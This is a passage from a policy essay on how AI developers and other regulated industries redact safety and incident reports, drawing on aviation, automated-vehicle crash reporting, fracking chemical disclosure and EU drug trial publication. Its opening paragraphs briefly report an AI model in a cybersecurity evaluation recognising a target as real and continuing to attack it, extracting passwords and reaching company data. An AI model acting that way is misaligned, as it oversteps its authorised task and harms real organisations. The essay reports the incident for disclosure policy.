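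Someone suing OpenAI would probably want these facts most, because they show what the company knew and when. OpenAI left them out of its July post but published them five weeks later, and conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. So the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't always stop a company from disclosing its own mistakes.

Anthropic was also candid about its models' conduct, disclosing that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that a target was real and kept attacking it. But it did not name the victims, and it promised to release only one transcript, lightly redacted. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it was withholding the others "to protect the organizations affected" and would try to release them later. This reason is plausible, since the models had extracted passwords and, in one case, reached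 several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic was also discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts. Sharing them should not waive any privilege, because Anthropic's tests had produced them before anyone sought legal advice.

Neither company cited a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation in its July post as a reason to withhold anything. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was looking into both companies over the summer, and CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed them. A subpoena from the commission doesn't normally stop a company from publishing its own account of events, so it would be a weak basis for withholding information on compliance grounds.

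Readers can't tell from the posts whether either company also withheld information on legal advice. A company that writes a public account from scratch has no redactions to mark, even if its lawyers hold a fuller version. Omissions made because of privilege therefore tend to be unmarked, and the legal advice behind them is also privileged.

The companies had a lot of discretion over all this, and California's incident reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face hack. In a letter dated 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the British AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

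### What lawsuits bring into the open

Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose information it would not have published. Authors who sued Meta for training its models on their books obtained internal messages about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. Meta asked the court to keep much of this material out of the public file. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in January 2025, finding that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. In one message, an employee had warned that press coverage of Meta's use of pirated data might weaken its position with regulators.

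Most of what the two sides in a lawsuit exchange never reaches the public. Courts usually issue a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential and forbids the other to use them outside the case. In the copyright lawsuits that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts can search but the public can't.

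In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, a company needs only "good cause" to keep a document exchanged in discovery confidential, but it needs "compelling reasons" once someone attaches the document to an important motion. Judges therefore look closely only at the documents that the parties choose to rely on, and a case may settle before then. Capital One had to give Mandiant's report to its customers' lawyers under a protective order, and later settled for $190 million. Other banks might have used the report to improve their own defences, but they had no right to read it.

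### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation regulators have tried to get more incident reports by making it safer to admit a mistake. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

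The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by offering immunity to pilots who reported their errors. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which had no power over them, collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, even if the FAA learns about it in another way. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on their record. NASA has received more than two million reports.

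That total can't show how many people would have reported without the immunity. Denmark provides a better comparison. In 2001 it protected aviation staff from punishment for most errors they reported in confidence. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports must have been about other problems that had gone unrecorded. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity can't explain the whole increase.

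Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will learn from them. In 2009 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for making too little use of reports from similar programmes that airlines run for their own staff. American courts have disagreed about whether crash victims may obtain those reports. A judge in Florida gave one airline's reports a qualified privilege in 1997, but a judge in Kentucky ordered another airline to hand over its reports in 2008.

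Aviation also limits how accident investigations can be used in lawsuits, much as Schwarcz and colleagues recommend for data breaches. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what happened, but people suing for damages can't use its conclusions as evidence and have to prove their case from the underlying facts.

A confidential reporting channel for AI could add employees' accounts of an incident to what model transcripts show. OpenAI reconstructed in detail what its agents had done, but the warning signs in May and June depended on what particular employees saw and whom they told. An engineer who had dismissed an alert might report it to a body like NASA more readily than to a manager or a regulator. State whistleblower protections cover employees who report their company's dangerous conduct, not their own mistakes. Anonymity would be harder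 to achieve than in aviation, since only a few companies train frontier models and colleagues might easily guess who had written a report. Any immunity should cover the employee but not the company. NASA's system protects pilots from losing their licences, but it does not protect an airline from lawsuits by the families of passengers killed in a crash.

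## Trade secret claims in crash, chemical and drug trial reporting

NASA's system encourages reports by protecting the people who make them. Regulators of cars, oil wells and medicines have a different problem, because the companies that file the reports claim parts of them as trade secrets. In American crash reporting, a company can hide text as soon as it makes a claim, though the regulator may reject the claim later. In the main register of fracking chemicals, companies decide for themselves what is a trade secret. The European Medicines Agency rules on each claim before publishing anything.

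### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving "Level 2" driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system, like the one in a Waymo taxi, is supposed to do all the driving. Companies must report a serious crash if either system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

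The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), gives companies five days to report the worst crashes. They can claim confidentiality for only three parts of the form:

- the version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions the system was designed for
- the narrative, a written account of the crash

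NHTSA ruled out confidentiality claims for everything else because police records and public databases already contain that kind of information. In the narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and it must send the full text and its reasons to the agency's chief counsel. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the text stays confidential until the chief counsel decides, however long that takes.

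Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of its driver assistance crash reports every year. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, roughly 85% of the industry's total, so about 85% of all narratives are missing. Its higher count doesn't show that its system is more dangerous. NHTSA warns that companies whose cars automatically transmit crash data hear about more crashes, and no company has to report how far its vehicles drive.

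Tesla also redacted every crash narrative about its robotaxis until May 2026. Waymo and the other automated vehicle operators gave detailed accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo may have had less to lose from disclosure, as Fortune (2026) reported that its fleet had 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Under economists' unravelling argument, companies with good records are expected to disclose first.

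### What a redacted entry still shows

A redacted entry gives the city, month, time of day, vehicle, type of road and speed before the crash. Lambert compares these details with local news stories to identify fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that this investigation has since identified three more. The entries give much less information about causes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla redacted the reasons.

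In May, Tesla restored the redacted narratives of its 17 robotaxi crashes, so readers could compare the two versions. In seven crashes, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or barely moving. In five, the automated system hit a stationary object, such as an electrical pole or a parked tow truck. In two, a remote human operator had taken control and driven into an obstacle. The other three involved a dog, a reversing car and a punctured tyre.

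A competitor would probably have learned nothing useful from reading that a pickup truck had driven into a Tesla at a stop sign. Readers who assumed the worst about the missing text would have judged Tesla too harshly in many of these cases. They would also have missed a real problem with remote driving. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence. The entry for that crash showed a car hitting a fixed object at 8 mph and causing a minor injury, so a reader would naturally have blamed the software.

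Tesla still redacts its driver assistance reports. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports Tesla's argument that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of the software works. That is a plausible reason to hide the version number, since thousands of reports sorted by version would reveal a lot about Tesla's progress, but a weaker reason to hide the whole account of a single crash. According to Torque News, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions in crash narratives might go beyond confidential business information.

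### Why Tesla's secrecy has survived in court

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for fuller records, but in March 2026 a federal court in Washington upheld the agency's decision to withhold Tesla's software versions and narratives. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises two parts of the reasoning that would also matter for AI.

The court considered how Tesla itself customarily treats the information, so other carmakers' openness didn't count against Tesla, and its own habit of redacting everything helped its case. The court also noted that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, with few exceptions, so Tesla had reasonably come to rely on that confidentiality. Hattingh feared that exemptions in AI laws would create the same reliance.

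NHTSA lost on some points. It had not justified its redactions of other manufacturers' information, and the court could not yet decide whether publishing Tesla's operational design domain data would cause harm. The Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025) describes an earlier case in which the court also rejected a requester's argument that a confidentiality claim expires if NHTSA takes more than 20 working days to rule on it after a public records request.

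The 2025 amendment left the three confidential fields in place but reduced the number of crashes that companies must report. Consumer Reports pointed out that companies no longer have to report a driver assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. Such a crash now leaves no entry, so nobody can match it to a news story. Consumer Reports supported keeping the programme in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), but objected that companies can still redact potentially critical details. The order expires in April 2028, and Sidley notes that NHTSA's 2026 agenda includes a proposed rule that would largely make it permanent. The rulemaking would be an opportunity to change the redaction terms.

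NHTSA can still read the full reports and act on them. In September 2025 it opened an audit because many of Tesla's reports had arrived months after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In March 2026 it asked Tesla for more data on eight crashes, and Tesla asked for the marked material in its reply to be kept secret as well, according to its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The public knows about these inquiries but can't judge whether NHTSA is asking the right questions.

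### Fracking chemicals and the FracFocus register

In fracking, companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil or gas. People living nearby worry about its effect on their water. By 2015, 28 American states required companies to report the chemicals, and 23 of those states used the online register FracFocus for the reports, according to Harvard Law School. The operator files a form for each well and can write "proprietary" or "trade secret" in place of a chemical's name.

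Trellis reports that FracFocus set no limits of its own on trade secret claims. FracFocus is also outside the public records laws, so a landowner who doubts a claim can't demand an answer from it. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013) notes that the landowner can't petition the state either, unless the company also reported to it.

State rules differ widely. Texas lets landowners, their neighbours and state agencies challenge a trade secret claim. Wyoming requires companies to justify their claims to officials, and environmental groups sued in 2012 because they thought the officials were approving too many. California's 2013 fracking law goes furthest by barring companies from treating the names of the chemicals in their additives as trade secrets. The law is in the part of the Public Resources Code that Hattingh cites as a precedent for AI.

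The Environmental Protection Agency found that companies had withheld 11% of ingredients on early fracking disclosure forms, and at least one ingredient at 70% of wells, Hart Energy reports. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analysed 96,449 forms from March 2011 to April 2015. It found that the share of ingredients withheld had risen to 16.5% on forms filed from 2013 onwards, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?*. Konschnik had expected companies to grow more comfortable with disclosure over time.

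Later research gives little sign of improvement. Underhill et al. (2024) found that the weight of chemicals whose identities companies withheld as trade secrets roughly quadrupled, from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 2.96 billion in 2022. Weight is relevant to water pollution, but it can rise because companies use more fluid, even if they claim secrecy no more often.

### Listing ingredients apart from products

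Konschnik and Dayalu also found a way for companies to disclose more without revealing their recipes. Companies usually listed each product they pumped into a well with its ingredients. When they instead listed all the chemicals together, without linking them to products, the withholding rate was more than 75% lower.

Suppose one product contains chemicals A and B, and another contains B and C. An ordinary form shows a competitor both recipes. A combined form lists A, B and C with the total amount of each, so the competitor can't tell which chemicals are in the same product. A doctor or a water tester still learns what to look for. If every company had switched to the combined form and behaved like those already using it, the 16.5% rate would have fallen to about 4%.

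That assumption may be too optimistic, because the companies that chose the combined format early were probably already more willing to disclose. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi explain that the format was widely encouraged from 2016 to protect companies from reverse engineering. The weight of withheld chemicals was still far higher in 2022 than in 2014. The combined format removes one good reason for secrecy, but companies can still withhold chemicals without a good reason if nobody checks their claims.

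### Whether disclosure reduced pollution

The economists Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon compared rivers before and after different states introduced disclosure rules. Concentrations of salts associated with fracking fell after the rules took effect. Companies also had fewer spills and used fewer toxic chemicals. The river measurements are especially useful because they don't depend on what the companies chose to report.

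Disclosure seems to have reduced pollution even though companies withheld more than a tenth of the ingredients. Even a partial list can let journalists and residents put pressure on a company. The study can't show whether a complete list would have reduced pollution further.

Companies were also right that some of their secrets were valuable. Fetter, Steck, Timmins and Wrenn studied wells in Pennsylvania and found that companies' chemical mixes became more alike after disclosure, which suggests that they copied each other. Some companies that copied selectively got more productive wells, but the most productive companies innovated less. Requiring AI developers to publish their testing methods might involve the same trade-off.

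### The European Medicines Agency's review

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale across the EU. Since 2016 it has published the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, which describe each trial's methods and results. The company first proposes redactions and justifies each one. The agency then tells the company which ones it accepts. According to LexBlog, the company has seven days to agree in writing and apply the agreed redactions before it submits the final version for publication.

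The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication* states that clinical data generally can't count as commercially confidential, although other information in a report occasionally may. A company that wants a passage withheld has to explain how releasing it would damage the company's economic interests, and just calling it commercially sensitive isn't enough. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical reports are confidential.

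The agency rejected 76% of the proposed redactions, according to Citeline's *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports*. In the reports it published on Covid-19 products, commercially confidential material made up only about 0.01% of the content, says the consultancy ProductLife Group. That is equivalent to one page in 10,000. (Patients' personal details are a separate ground for redaction and aren't part of this figure.)

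Checking takes time and staff. The agency originally had to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine. Mondaq reports that the deadline is now 120 days after the agency's medicines committee gives its opinion. That opinion usually comes about two months before the Commission's decision, so the total wait is similar.

A much longer delay began in 2018, when the agency suspended most of this work while moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies* describes the agency's plan to restart in stages from September 2023. The agency kept assessing new medicines during those five years, so it evidently considered publication easier to postpone. The industry group EFPIA had earlier proposed a cheaper system in which the agency would examine redactions only when someone asked for a document. The SEC now treats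 redacted contracts in much the same way.

Strict checking also gave drug companies a reason to leave secrets out of their reports altogether. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports advice from an official at the drug company Janssen that this is the safest way to protect them. Leaving out a secret does little harm if it is irrelevant to the trial, and a company can't leave out much that matters, because the agency needs a full account of the trial before it can approve the medicine.

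### How far the three systems can be compared

The closest common measure is the share of eligible material that companies withheld.

| | US driver assistance crashes | FracFocus | European drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a claim | NHTSA, after the company has hidden the text | Nobody at the register, though some states do | EMA, before publication |
| Share withheld | About 85% of narratives | 11% of ingredients, later 16.5% | About 0.01% of content |
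| Claims rejected | Few of Tesla's | Depends on the state | 76% |

Withholding is rarest where the regulator checks secrecy claims first, but the table exaggerates the effect of checking because it compares different kinds of material. A crash narrative is one of the most sensitive parts of a short form, while a clinical report can run to thousands of pages of routine tables. The order of the first two systems is also doubtful, because NHTSA has more power over secrecy claims than FracFocus does, yet a larger share of its narratives is missing.

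Going by the European figures, refusals seem to explain only part of the gap. If the 76% rejection rate had applied to the Covid-19 reports and the rejected passages had been of typical length, companies would have asked to redact only about 0.04% of the content. They may have asked for so little because they expected the agency to refuse weak claims, or because the reports contained few secrets. Patents often protect a drug by the time its trial results appear, whereas a fracking recipe may lose much of its value once competitors know it.

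The companies also differ in how much they redact. GM and Tesla report to the same agency under the same order, but GM redacts almost nothing and Tesla redacts almost everything. A stricter regulator would probably have changed Tesla's behaviour much more than GM's. The regulators also have different kinds of leverage. A drug company needs the European agency's favourable opinion to sell a new medicine across the EU, while FracFocus has no comparable power over an oil company.

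### What an AI regulator would need

The European procedure is the best of the three to copy for AI safety reports because it makes the developer defend each redaction to someone who can refuse it. Hattingh's proposal to let attorneys general contest redactions has the same basic aim. The EU's AI Office already receives the full model reports it would need to review redactions, but the code of practice gives it no role in approving what developers leave out of their public summaries. California would first have to require developers to submit the unredacted text.

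The regulator's workload looks manageable. If 5 to 15 developers each filed two reports a year with five redactions per report, the number in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, the regulator would have 50 to 150 claims to decide each year. At two working days per claim, that would take 100 to 300 days a year, roughly the work of one full-time specialist. Some developers would claim much more, and disputed cases would need lawyers, but the job would still be far smaller than reading every clinical report for a new medicine.

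Delay would be a bigger problem. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, so a 120-day review could hold up one report until after the next was due. A regulator could instead let developers publish immediately with the disputed passages blacked out, then order them to restore any passage whose claim failed. Claims would need to lapse if the regulator hadn't decided them by a firm deadline, perhaps 30 days. The Greenspan ruling suggests that the law should state this explicitly. The regulator would also have to refuse weak claims from the start, since NHTSA's routine approvals later helped Tesla in court.

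Regulators could decide some trade secret questions before any company files a report. NHTSA ruled out secrecy for most of its form, and California did the same for the names of fracking chemicals. An AI regulator could likewise decide that a safety test's error rate and pass mark are never trade secrets, even if its method is. The idea is the same as that behind the combined chemical list. But unlike a chemical's name, which is useful without the name of the product, an error rate is useful only alongside the result it qualifies, so the developer would have to publish the two together.

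The regulator would also need to specify what a report must contain. Otherwise, developers could follow the Janssen official's advice and leave out awkward material before the review began. Drug regulators can detect many such gaps because they know what a trial report should include. AI safety testing has fewer settled standards, so the regulator would need to update the required contents frequently.

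Claims about public safety would be the hardest to decide. A company loses money when a drug regulator wrongly publishes its commercial secret, but an AI regulator that wrongly published a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon couldn't take it back. The regulator would need experts who could recognise such a method, and the deadline shouldn't apply to these claims. The developer could withhold the passage while the experts decided, but it would have to describe publicly what it had removed and how the passage affected the report's conclusions.
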